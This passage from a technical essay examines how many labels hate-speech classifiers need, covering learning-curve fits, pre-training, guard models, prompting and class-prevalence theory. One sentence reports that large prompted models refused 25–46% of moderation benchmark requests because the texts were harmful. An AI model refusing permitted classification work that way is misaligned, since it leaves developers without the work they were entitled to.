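Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, repeated the experiment with 20, 200 and 2,000 labels and again found that the advantage of the English-first models shrank with more labels. At 2,000 labels, the monolingual model matched or outperformed them in most cases.

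The size of the head start depends on the language and on the English data. After tuning on the adversarial posts, the lead over the monolingual model at 20 labels was 16 to 23 points in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but only 4 or 5 in Arabic and Hindi. This agrees with *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), which studied transfer among 14 languages and found that linguistic similarity predicted which pairs work well better than the datasets' overlap in time or difference in size. But similarity can't fully explain the pattern here, because after tuning on ordinary English tweets instead, the lead was larger in Arabic (13 points) than in Spanish (9). The five datasets also differ in topic and in their share of hateful tweets, so comparisons between languages are weak evidence about the effect of language itself.

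A developer whose target language is far from English might do better starting with labelled data in a related language. Röttger and colleagues note that they chose English because it is the most available, and that it is not necessarily the best choice.

### How well the line fits

The table compares the average scores of the two Spanish models with their fitted lines.

| Labels | Monolingual, measured | Monolingual, line | English-first, measured | English-first, line |
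|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For the English-first model, the line stays within about a point of every average. For the monolingual model, it is too high at the start, too low in the middle and 5 points too high at the end. This pattern of errors means the true relationship is curved, so a straight line cannot fit it.

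The bend is clearer in the individual doublings. Doubling the monolingual model's training set from 10, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labels gained 4, 7, 6, 7, 3 and 1 points respectively. The line gives 5.5 points for each doubling, so it understates most of the early gains and overstates the last by a factor of about five.

A regression line can have a high R² and still fit poorly at the largest training-set size. The monolingual model's average score rose by 38 points over the whole range, and R² measures the errors relative to that large variation, so missing the last point by 5 barely lowers it. The English-first model has the lower R², even though its line is much closer to the data, because its scores varied less to begin with. The small training sets also largely determine where the line goes, since five of the 12 sizes are 50 or below and only two are 1,000 or above. A team deciding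 whether to label its third thousand posts needs the line to be accurate at the large sizes.

The other languages show the same problem. This table uses the corrected rows to compare, in points, the fitted line's gain per doubling with the measured gain from 1,000 to 2,000 labels. The published averages are rounded to two decimals, so each measured gain could be off by up to a point.

| Language | Monolingual, line | Monolingual, measured | English-first, line | English-first, measured |
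|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.49 | 1 | 2.52 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 4.65 | 2 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2.04 | 2 | 1.13 | 1 |
| Arabic | 4.21 | 0 | 2.71 | 2 |
| Italian | 6.00 | 1 | 1.89 | 1 |

Averaged over the five languages, the log-linear fit predicts a gain of 4.5 points from the last doubling of dataset size for the monolingual models, but they gained only 1.2. For the English-first models, it predicts 1.9 points, and they gained 1.0. The fit therefore overestimates the gain by much more for models that weren't trained on English first.

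Hindi appears to be an exception, but the fitted line matches its last doubling partly by luck, because the line averages a flat start with a later rise. The monolingual Hindi model stayed at 0.47 from 10 to 50 labels, which is what a classifier that never flags anything would score on that test set, and then climbed to 0.60.

The training procedure may have contributed to these slow starts. Training adjusted the model once for every batch of up to 16 tweets and went through the data five times, so a classifier with 10 tweets got 5 adjustments and one with 2,000 tweets got 625. Some of the early rise could therefore come from longer training rather than extra labels, and training longer on the small sets might have raised the early scores and made the curves less steep. Viering and Loog recommend retuning the training settings at each dataset size, since the best values can depend strongly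 on it.

The reproduction by Goldzycher and colleagues gives some reason for caution about how sharply the curve flattens. In the original experiment, the monolingual Spanish model gained 22 points from 20 to 200 labels and 12 from 200 to 2,000. In the reproduction, it gained 19 and 17. A log-linear fit with the original slope gives 18 points per tenfold increase, so the reproduction's three scores lie almost exactly on a straight line. Across all five languages, the monolingual models gained an average of 20 points and then 7 in the original, but 16 and then 11 in the reproduction. In Hindi and Arabic, the second gain was larger than the first.

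Both experiments still show strongly diminishing returns per label, because the second step used ten times as many labels. But averages over ten seeds evidently shift by several points when someone else reruns the code, and a team should treat its own curve as at least that uncertain. The reproduction included no dataset sizes between 200 and 2,000, so we can't tell from it whether the last doubling helped as little as it did in the original.

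### Why a logarithm works for a while

A logarithm resembles the power law, error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c, when the exponent b is small. Since n^(−b) is the same as e^(−b·ln n), it can be expanded as a series:

n^(−b) = 1 − b·ln n + (b·ln n)²/2 − …

If b·ln n is small, the squared and higher terms hardly matter, so error ≈ (a + c) − ab·ln n, a straight line in ln n with slope −ab. A straight line is also accurate around any other starting size n₀ as long as b·ln(n/n₀) is small, which is the case when the exponent b is small or the range of sizes is short.

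Under a power law, each doubling of the dataset gains 2^(−b) times as much as the previous one. If b is 0.1, the doubling from 1,000 labels gains 63% as much as the doubling from 10. A curve like the English-first one gains only two or three points per doubling, so with scores rounded to the nearest point, such a slow decline in gains would be hard to notice. If b is 0.5, the doubling from 1,000 gains only 10% as much, and the curve would clearly not be a straight line.

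The monolingual curves are harder to describe because their gains per doubling of the dataset first rise and then fall. A power law can't reproduce the rise. The straight line, fitted over the whole range, averages over a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end.

Even a line that fits the data well must fail at some dataset size, because F1 cannot exceed 1. The monolingual Spanish line reaches 1 at N = e^((1 − 0.2879)/0.0792), or about 8,000 labels, which is only four times the largest training set. The English-first line reaches 1 at about 215,000 labels. Both lines fail well before they reach 1, because the real plateau is lower.

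### What to fit instead

Viering and Loog advise using a formula that, unlike the log-linear fit, allows some error to remain however much data there is. They also recommend fitting the formula to the scores themselves, trying several formulas, and holding back part of the learning curve as a test. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) considers three candidates for language tasks: an exponential with two adjustable constants, a power law with three, and a power law with four. Extra constants add flexibility, but a team with only four or five training-set sizes can't estimate four constants reliably.

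The Spanish averages show why the held-back test matters. Suppose a team had stopped at 500 labels and fitted three formulas to the monolingual model's scores at 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 labels, leaving out the smaller sizes, where the model was close to chance. The table shows what each formula would have predicted.

| Formula | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.87 | 0.94 |
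| Power law, plateau at most 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Exponential | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Measured | 0.83 | 0.84 |

All three formulas pass within about a point of the six averages, and the logarithm accounts for more than 99% of their variation. At 2,000 labels, however, the logarithm is off by 10 points. The power law does better, but only when its plateau is limited. Without the limit, the best fit levels off above 1, which is impossible. The exponential flattens too soon.

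*Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) fitted power laws to learning curves with a median error below 0.001, but concluded that more research was needed before anyone used such curves to predict performance with more data than they had.

Since no formula is reliable, a team can use several and look at the spread of their estimates. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) tested four formulas on image tasks. They fitted each formula to a small part of a dataset, used it to estimate how much data a target score would take, and checked the estimate against the rest of the dataset. When they had to collect all the data in one go, the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root underestimated the amount needed on almost every dataset. The arctangent formula's estimates were sometimes five times too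 high, and on one task more than ten times too high.

The arctangent formula also had the smallest errors when predicting scores on all the image classification datasets. A formula that predicts scores well can still misjudge how many labels a target score needs, because the learning curve is usually nearly flat near the target, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number of labels. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, errors of 1 to 6 points in predicted accuracy led to errors of 120,000 to 310,000 images, when the true requirement was 900,000. The Spanish line has the same problem on a smaller scale. It predicts that a macro F1 of 0.84 needs about 1,070 labels, but the classifier needed roughly 2,000.

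For image classification, the true data requirement fell between the lowest and highest estimates from a wider set of eight formulas more than 80% of the time. But for one task, locating objects in three dimensions, the estimates ranged from about half the true amount to 30 or 40 times as much.

Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also suggest aiming slightly above the real target, by a margin chosen by testing the procedure on an earlier dataset. These results come from vision models with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, so the exact margins won't carry over to moderation. The reasons for refitting still apply, because each round adds a point to the curve closer to the target.

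Another option is to let the curve follow different rules for small and large training sets. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) used a piecewise power law, which on average extrapolated from few to many images better than an ordinary power law, a logarithm, an arctangent or an algebraic formula. A piecewise power law would suit curves like the monolingual ones, which start slowly, but fitting it requires results from enough training-set sizes to show where the rule changes.

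Even with all the Spanish data up to 2,000 labels, a power law leaves the plateau uncertain. Fitted to training sets of 50 labels or more, it has an exponent of 0.43 and a plateau of 0.92. Leaving out the 50-label set raises the exponent to 0.61 and lowers the plateau by 4 points, to 0.88. The predicted gain from the next doubling changes much less, from 1.8 points to 1.3. The log-linear fit predicts a gain of 5.5 points.

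## How the starting model changes the number of labels needed

The number of labels a classifier needs to reach a given score on the same posts can vary widely with the model it started from. Röttger and colleagues needed about a hundred fewer Spanish labels when they first fine-tuned the model on English hate speech. Pre-training similarly reduces the number of labels needed compared with training a classifier from scratch.

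### What pre-training contributes

The simplest text classifiers represent a post as a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs. A few labelled posts can teach such a classifier that "vermin" is often hateful, but it needs other labelled posts to learn the same about "cockroaches". A pre-trained model represents the two words similarly because people use them in similar contexts, so a label on a post with one also affects the score of posts with the other. The model then needs labels mainly to learn which posts the policy prohibits.

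The line between allowed and banned posts differs between platforms, so a model cannot learn it from general text. On Pleroma, for example, independently run social media servers each set their own rules. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2022) scored posts from 30 of these servers with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity rater. Perspective rated 81% of the posts on one adult-themed server as toxic, mainly because they were about sex. The server's administrator would presumably allow most of them.

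A simple way to model the head start is to treat pre-training as k free labels, which changes the power law to

error(n) = a·(n + k)^(−b) + c

Suppose that k is 300 and that the other constants are the ones used earlier for the team with 1,000 labels. The macro F1 is then:

| Labels | No head start | Head start of 300 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.514 | 0.672 |
| 200 | 0.607 | 0.689 |
| 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.742 |
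| 4,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The second curve starts 16 points higher, flattens earlier and ends at almost the same level as the first. Doubling from 100 to 200 labels adds 9.3 points on the first curve but only 1.7 on the second.

The starting model can also change the level at which performance plateaus. As Bin Zia and colleagues point out, a bag-of-words model can't distinguish "you are stupid" from "are you stupid", and no number of labels will change that. In the study of maritime distress messages, RoBERTa levelled off three or four points above logistic regression.

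A better starting model can also fail to help when there are very few labels, because fine-tuning on a handful of examples is unstable, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes. Two runs on the same 30 posts may produce quite different classifiers.

### Classifiers without pre-training

In *Detecting Toxic Content Online and the Effect of Training Data* (2019), Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner compared three methods, deliberately using no pre-trained word representations. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes using weighted counts of words and word pairs. The other two were neural networks, a CNN that looks for informative sequences of a few words and an LSTM that processes a comment word by word. The researchers trained all three on random subsets of 16,225 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, ranging from 5% to 100% of the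 data.

The CNN did best at every dataset size, although the usual view was that neural networks need a lot of data. On the full dataset its F1 was 85.8%, against 83.8% for the LSTM and 79.2% for the SVM. These figures don't show how many labels it takes to find harmful posts, because the team had removed all the harmless comments and the classifiers only had to sort toxic comments into types such as insults and threats.

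Bin Zia and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect toxic posts on each of the 30 servers, using Perspective's ratings in place of human labels. Many Pleroma servers run on hardware as modest as a Raspberry Pi, so the team used logistic regression on bags of words instead of a pretrained model such as BERT. The average macro F1 was 0.52 with 500 training posts and 0.75 with 10,000. About 12% of posts were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score 0.47, and training on 500 labels was only slightly better. The monolingual Spanish transformer had reached 0.80 with 500 labels, though on a different task with a different share of positives.

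The team describes its curves as levelling off after about 6,000 posts. But the same kind of classifier averaged 0.84 when trained on 80% of the posts available to each server, nine points higher than at 10,000 posts. The curves may have looked flat only because going from 6,000 to 10,000 posts adds just two-thirds more data.

On average, the servers needed more than 10,000 labelled posts to reach a macro F1 of 0.80. This is a useful warning for anyone who has to run a bag-of-words model, but it doesn't justify budgeting for 10,000 labels when fine-tuning a pre-trained one.

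*Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) compared old and new methods more fairly by giving them the same labels. It used Wikipedia comments, 11.7% of which contained a personal attack, and training sets of 16 to 1,024 comments. With attacks at their natural frequency, Naive Bayes, a classical word-count method, stayed below a macro F1 of 0.5 at every size. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, eventually scored higher than any other method in the study.

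Pre-training mattered much less when half of the training and test comments were attacks. The word-count methods then reached about 0.8 with around 150 labels, and DistilBERT overtook them only after about 250. As in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, DistilBERT's slow start may have come partly from too little training, since training on 128 labels updated the model only 48 times.

### Language models trained as safety filters

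Chatbot developers now fine-tune models with billions of parameters as safety filters, also called guard models, which judge whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful. These models start with far more knowledge than BERT, so one would expect their performance to level off with fewer labels.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each training example included a label and an explanation of that label written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The team drew four random training sets of each size and averaged the F1 for harmful content over several public benchmarks.

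| Training examples | Mean F1 | Standard deviation across training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

This curve flattens. The last doubling gained 1.2 points, and a model trained on the full dataset, which is many times larger, scored 0.841. The spread between training sets had already shrunk at 1,000 examples. The small differences after that mean little because there were only four sets per size.

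However, much of the early rise seems to come from longer training rather than the extra examples. Each model went through its training set five times, so a model with 5,000 examples was updated ten times as often as one with 500. In another experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, which gives the same number of updates as 5,000 examples with five passes. The F1 was 0.828, the same as 2,500 examples achieved with five passes. This experiment used only one training set, but a lucky draw could hardly account for a gain of eight points over five passes on 500 examples. If the other settings were the same, ten times as many examples added only about one point when the number of updates was equal.

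The benchmarks in the average also followed different trends. On prompts from the same source as the training data, F1 kept rising, from 0.852 with 500 examples (and 50 passes) to 0.869 with 5,000 and 0.882 with the full dataset. On ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot, F1 rose from 0.732 to 0.750 and then fell to 0.725. Most of the other benchmarks consist of prompts that researchers wrote or selected to test safety, so their topics and share of harmful items don't match real traffic.

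Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a similar filter on between 100,358 and 127,544 examples and concluded that more data improves performance. Their largest model had an F1 on harmful prompts of 77.8% with the smallest dataset and 80.4% with the largest. But these scores do not form a learning curve. The full training data combine four datasets, and the sizes show that each smaller version leaves out exactly one of them:

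| Dataset left out | Examples removed | Loss in F1, points |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 2.5 |
| Aegis | 10,798 | 0.1 |
| ToxicChat | 2,801 | 0.2 |

The results therefore measure what each dataset contributes but can't show whether performance has levelled off. Several benchmarks are also the test portions of these datasets, which favours a model trained on all of them.

Adding data from a new source can even make a classifier worse. Liu and colleagues also trained filters without explanations, first on the largest dataset alone and then on all four. The average F1 of the eight-billion-parameter version fell from 78.9% to 67.5%, while the scores of the two smaller versions changed by less than a point. This may be because the four datasets were labelled using different definitions of harmful content, so some of the added labels contradicted the original ones.

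*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter whose F1 was still rising when it was trained on all the available data. The filter is a small classifier trained on a chatbot's internal state just after the chatbot produces the first word, or part of a word, of its reply. It predicts whether the finished reply will be harmful, and the chatbot itself is left unchanged. F1 was 63.4% with a quarter of the training data, 68.6% with half, 70.0% with three-quarters and 72.1% with all of it. The first doubling of the data raised F1 by 5.2 points and the second by 3.5.

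The full training set was small, which may be why the curve was still rising. The team's published counts imply about 2,100 or 2,400 examples, depending on which of two chatbots wrote the replies. Wang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply, and it scored the same 49.84% at all four training-set sizes. It more likely learned nothing than reached a plateau.

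The test set was easier than real traffic in one respect, because the team kept only the replies that three language models all labelled the same way. This removed 24% of one chatbot's replies and 13% of the other's, presumably including many of the hardest. It also left only about 260 or 300 replies for testing, so a two-point difference could reflect only a handful of replies.

### Prompting without labels

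In zero-shot prompting, a developer instructs a large language model to classify a post, without fine-tuning the model. In few-shot prompting, the instructions also include a few labelled examples.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* expresses the value of a prompt as a number of labels, a method it takes from earlier work by Le Scao and Rush. A developer measures the prompted model's score, then uses a fine-tuned classifier's learning curve to find how many labels the classifier would need to match it. Suppose the team with 1,000 labels tries a prompted model that scores 0.78. By the power law fitted earlier, the team's own classifier would need 4,000 labels to match that, so the prompt saves 3,000 labels, or $1,800. By the exponential formula, the classifier would need only 2,000 labels, so the prompt saves $600.

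When the prompted and fine-tuned models are the same size, fine-tuning overtakes prompting with relatively few labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.774 on the benchmarks of Sreedhar and colleagues before fine-tuning. With five passes over the training data, the fine-tuned version would overtake that score at roughly 900 examples, judging by its scores at 500 and 1,000. With 50 passes, it was already well ahead at 500. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model for hate speech clearly improved on prompting the same model, but its result for the fully trained model doesn't show how many labels were needed to overtake prompting.

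A stronger prompted model is harder to beat. On the Wikipedia comments, with attacks at their natural frequency, GPT-4 scored about 0.8 without any labels. DistilBERT's best score was higher, so it overtook GPT-4 somewhere before 1,024 labels. Castro-González and colleagues still judged the two approaches about equal on this task. The comments had been public since 2017, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them. The team checked for this problem with new film reviews, but not with new abusive comments.

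*AfriHate* (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on hate speech and abuse in African languages. Its overall F1 was 61.9% with no examples and 70.8% with 20, generally worse than models fine-tuned on the full training data. But it beat a model fine-tuned on the same language at detecting hate by 44 points in Algerian Arabic, 15 in Somali and 46 in Yoruba. The full datasets in those languages were evidently not enough for fine-tuning to match GPT-4o on the hateful class.

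Liu and colleagues compared their filter with several large prompted models. The filter averaged 84.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79.9% and GPT-4o scored 73.7%, or 78.6% when asked to reason step by step. The large models' scores probably understate what they can do, because they refused between 25% and 46% of requests on average, and the team counted every refusal as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". The models apparently refused because the requests contained harmful text. A developer using a version that doesn't refuse might get quite different results.

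Fine-tuned filters can also do much worse than prompted models when the policy changes. In the same comparison, Llama Guard 3, which Meta had fine-tuned for its own safety categories, scored only 63.3%, well below every version of GPT-4 that the team prompted. Sreedhar and colleagues found something similar with policies that none of their filters had been trained on. WildGuard, an existing filter that does not take the policy as input, averaged 0.688, while the untuned Llama model averaged 0.788. A fine-tuned Llama that received the policy scored 0.845, even without reasoning. So the fine-tuned model could still follow a new policy, as long as the policy was in the prompt.

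The number of labels a fine-tuned classifier needs to outperform a prompted model depends on how strong the prompted model is and how closely the labels match the current policy. Several hundred labels can be enough to outperform a small model, and about a thousand were enough to outperform GPT-4 on one dataset. OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands of good labels is the size of its training sets, not a measurement of how many labels were needed to outperform a prompted model. The large general-purpose models in these comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones are much stronger, so I expect that outperforming them takes more labels, but none of these studies measured how many more.

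Few-shot prompting takes little effort to try before labelling thousands of posts, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *AfriHate*, the first five examples raised the scores of several open models by about 20 points, and increasing to 10 or 20 examples added only about three more, so returns diminish even within the prompt. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) also found that few-shot prompting substantially improved on zero-shot prompting for hate speech. *From Specialization to Generalization*, however, found no few-shot prompt that matched its zero-shot one.

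Prompted models also apply their own thresholds for what counts as abusive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes research in which some models labelled too little content as abusive and others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. A developer could detect such a bias with a modest labelled test set, which a prompted model needs anyway, and perhaps correct it by rewording the policy.

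A team can also combine the two approaches by having prompted models label the training data for a smaller classifier. Kath and colleagues cite work on media bias in which three language models labelled 48,330 examples by majority vote. Classifiers trained on these labels scored 5–9% higher than the language models on a measure of agreement with the correct labels. Media bias is a different task from hate speech, and the survey warns that models can pass on their own biases when they label abuse. If the approach also works for hate speech, human labels would be most useful for testing the classifier and for the cases where the models disagree.

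## Why the number of positives matters more than the total

The learning curves described so far count every label equally. This can mislead when the content is rare, because a classifier usually learns much more from a labelled harmful post than from another harmless one. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the rate in the random sample of Nigerian tweets, a team that labels posts at random must label about 625,000 to collect 1,000 positives, which costs $375,000 at 60 cents a post.

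| Share of positives | Positives in 2,000 labels | Labels needed for 1,000 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 840 | 2,400 |
| 12% | 240 | 8,300 |
| 1% | 20 | 100,000 |
| 0.16% | 3 | 625,000 |

At 0.16% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains 1.6 positives on average and has a 20% chance of containing none. Another 1,000 labels add one or two more. A curve of performance against total labels will look flat over this range because the classifier has trained on so few positives that it still performs near chance. A team that mistakes this for a plateau will stop labelling too early.

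Something similar may have happened on a small scale in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where the monolingual Hindi model scored no better than chance with 10 to 50 labels. Because 12% of the Hindi tweets were labelled hateful, 50 labels included about six positives, compared with about 21 in 50 Italian labels.

Plotting the score against the number of positives makes the two kinds of flatness easier to tell apart. If the prevalence is π, then n random labels contain about πn positives. If only the positives matter, the power law becomes a·(πn)^(−b) + c. When plotted against n on a logarithmic axis, the curve moves to the right as prevalence falls but keeps its shape. Going from 30% positives to 0.16% moves it by a factor of about 188, so a team would need about 188,000 random labels to reach the score that 1,000 labels would give at 30%.

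### How prevalence determines precision

Rarity also lowers the precision of a classifier that has not changed at all. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows how precision depends on the true positive rate (TPR, the same as recall), the false positive rate (FPR) and the balance of classes in the test set. In terms of prevalence, the relationship is

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

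The numerator is the share of all posts that are positives and that the classifier flags. The denominator adds the negatives that it flags by mistake. For a classifier with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 on positives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 76% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 38% | 0.46 |
| 0.16% | 9% | 0.15 |

To keep its 96% precision at a prevalence of 0.16%, the classifier could flag only about one negative in 27,000, instead of one in 100. It therefore has to learn both what harmful posts look like and which harmless posts resemble them. This clearly requires positives, but theorists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how many negatives it requires.

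### Wang's theorem

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that when positives are rare enough, the accuracy of a logistic regression depends on how many positives it has seen, and hardly at all on the total. Logistic regression models the log-odds that an item is positive as a weighted sum of its features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·x

Here p is the probability that the item is positive, x is its list of features (for example, word counts), β is the list of weights, and α is a constant that sets how rare positives are overall. Let n1 be the number of positives in the training data. By the theorem, as the dataset grows, √n1 times the error in the estimated α and β approaches a normal distribution with a fixed variance. The typical error is therefore proportional to n1^(−1/2), a formula that does not include the total number of examples. Halving the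 error takes four times as many positives.

To set a word's weight, which reflects how strongly the word signals abuse, the program in effect compares how often the word occurs in positives and in negatives. With 100 positives and 60,000 negatives, it can estimate the rate among negatives almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 positives. In the simplest case, where the features have almost no effect, Wang's formulas give a variance for the estimates proportional to 1/n1 + 1/n0, where n1 is the number of positives and n0 the number of negatives. With as many negatives as positives, the variance is twice what it would be with unlimited negatives. Ten negatives per positive bring it to within 10% of that minimum, so adding more would reduce it only slightly.

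Wang checked the theorem on simulated data. The number of examples rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000 while the average number of positives rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the estimated weight fell by a factor of nine, roughly matching the eightfold rise in positives rather than the thousandfold rise in examples.

A developer can therefore discard most of the negatives with little or no loss of accuracy, if the rest still far outnumber the positives. In another simulation, with 100,000 examples and about 400 positives, keeping roughly as many negatives as positives made the estimates clearly worse. Keeping more than a tenth of the negatives, or about 25 per positive, gave almost the same accuracy as keeping them all. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023) add in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that extra negatives can still make the estimates more precise,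 though they don't change the rate at which the error shrinks.

Discarding negatives also makes positives look more common than they are, so the developer has to correct α by adding the logarithm of the share of negatives kept. If that share is 10%, the correction is −2.3, which lowers a predicted probability of 0.5 to about 0.09.

All this saves computing time but not labelling, because somebody has to read a post to know it is a negative. A team could skip the reading and treat random unlabelled posts as negatives, since 99.84% of them are. But 10,000 such posts would include about 16 positives, and training on these as negatives would teach the classifier to label similar posts as negative.

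The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The log-odds really are a weighted sum of the features, and the examples are independent.
- Extreme feature values are very rare, and no feature is redundant.
- As the dataset grows, the prevalence falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the number of positives keeps rising.
- The weights stay fixed while this happens, so positives become improbable whatever their features.

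Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, allowed any sufficiently smooth function, such as a neural network, in place of the weighted sum and obtained the same n1^(−1/2) rate. Their proof still assumes that the model is correct. In a simulation with an incorrect model, increasing the positives eightfold and the total number of examples 1,000-fold cut the variance by a factor of 21. The error still followed the number of positives much more closely than the total, though less closely than with the correct model.

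They also state their assumption that no feature makes a positive likely. Phoning while driving raises the risk of a crash, but most drivers on the phone still do not crash, so the theory applies. It does not apply to COVID-19 infection, which may be rare in a population but is common among people who live with an infected person. Moderation is more like the infection example, because hate speech is rare overall but an explicit call to kill the members of an ethnic group is almost certain to be hate speech.

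### Juba and Le's bound

Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, start from the performance that a user wants. They show that high precision and high recall together require an overall error rate much lower than most classification tasks do. The argument takes a few lines of arithmetic:

1. The positives that the classifier misses make up π·(1 − recall) of all posts.
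2. The positives that it flags make up π·recall. For each of these there are (1 − precision)/precision false alarms, so false alarms make up π·recall·(1 − precision)/precision of all posts.
3. The overall error is the sum, π·[(1 − recall) + recall·(1 − precision)/precision].

If precision and recall are both 80%, the expression in square brackets is 0.4. This allows an error rate of 12% at 30% prevalence, but only 0.064%, or 6.4 posts in 10,000, at 0.16% prevalence. The latter is less than half the error rate of a program that flags nothing. More generally, Juba and Le prove that whenever precision is above 50%, the overall error is between π and 3π times the larger of 1 − precision and 1 − recall.

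A standard result from learning theory is that a developer needs on the order of d/ε examples to guarantee an error of at most ε, where d is the VC dimension of the family of possible classifiers. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the size of the largest set of items that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way, and for many families it is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. Since ε has to be proportional to the prevalence π, the number of examples has to be proportional to d/π. At 0.16% prevalence, that is 188 times as many as at 30%.

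A matching lower bound shows that with substantially fewer examples, on some tasks, a classifier in the family may fit every training example and still have poor precision or recall. These versions of the bounds assume that a perfect classifier exists. Juba and Le find a similar 1/π penalty when none does, if the aim is to get within a constant factor of the best available classifier. They leave open whether the penalty is 1/π or 1/π² for getting within a fixed distance of it.

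### Can the negatives go?

Under random sampling, the two results agree about the total number of labels. If that number is inversely proportional to the prevalence π, the expected number of positives is the same at every prevalence, as it would be if only positives mattered. But Wang's theorem implies that a developer can discard most of the negatives, while Juba and Le argue that a vast number of them is necessary to rule out classifiers with too many false alarms.

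To reach 80% precision and recall at 0.16% prevalence, a classifier can wrongly flag at most 0.032% of negatives, or about one in 3,100. Suppose a developer has kept only 100 random negatives. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, about 30 times too many, has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on those 100, in which case the training data would contain no evidence of the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one false positive from a classifier at the 0.032% limit, the developer would need about 9,300 negatives.

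Logistic regression avoids this problem by assuming that the log-odds are a weighted sum of known features. If this holds, a modest sample of negatives is enough to estimate the weights, and the formula can then score the harmless posts outside the sample. A more flexible classifier can do well on the sampled negatives but misclassify other harmless posts. For example, if the sample contains no posts about pest control, the classifier may learn that "vermin" signals hatred and flag every pest control post.

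The results also describe different situations. In Wang's limit, the probability that a post is harmful approaches zero whatever the post contains. A classifier might still rank such posts usefully, but it could flag almost none of them with 50% precision, the minimum that Juba and Le's theorem assumes.

The balance of the test set matters too. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a worst-case bound without assuming a simple formula for the classes. However much data there is on the common class, the error above the best achievable can fall no faster than the cube root of the number of rare examples rises, so halving it takes eight times as many rare examples. Discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size achieves this rate. But the bound is for a test set that is half positive,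 where wrongly flagging 1% of negatives adds only half a percentage point to the error. At 0.16% prevalence, flagging 1% of negatives would produce about six false alarms for every positive in the data.

Their experiment with neural networks shows how much the rarer class can matter under balanced scoring. They began with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, using 80% for training and the rest for validation. Adding only dog pictures raised accuracy by about six points. Adding only cat pictures raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio raised accuracy less than two points more than adding the dog pictures alone.

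Neither Wang's theorem nor the bound of Juba and Le strictly applies to a fine-tuned language model. The bound covers the worst classifier that fits the training data. BERT's smaller standard version has about 110 million parameters, so at 0.16% prevalence the bound would require hundreds of billions of labels. Pre-training evidently keeps fine-tuning away from most of the bad classifiers that the bound covers. Wang's theorem comes closest to applying when a developer leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the output layer, which is a logistic regression on the 768 numbers that BERT produces for each text. Even then, the theorem describes what happens when positives are plentiful, and 1,000 positives would be hardly more than one per weight. If the developer fine-tunes the whole network, many settings of the parameters produce identical outputs, so the estimates have no single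 true value to approach.

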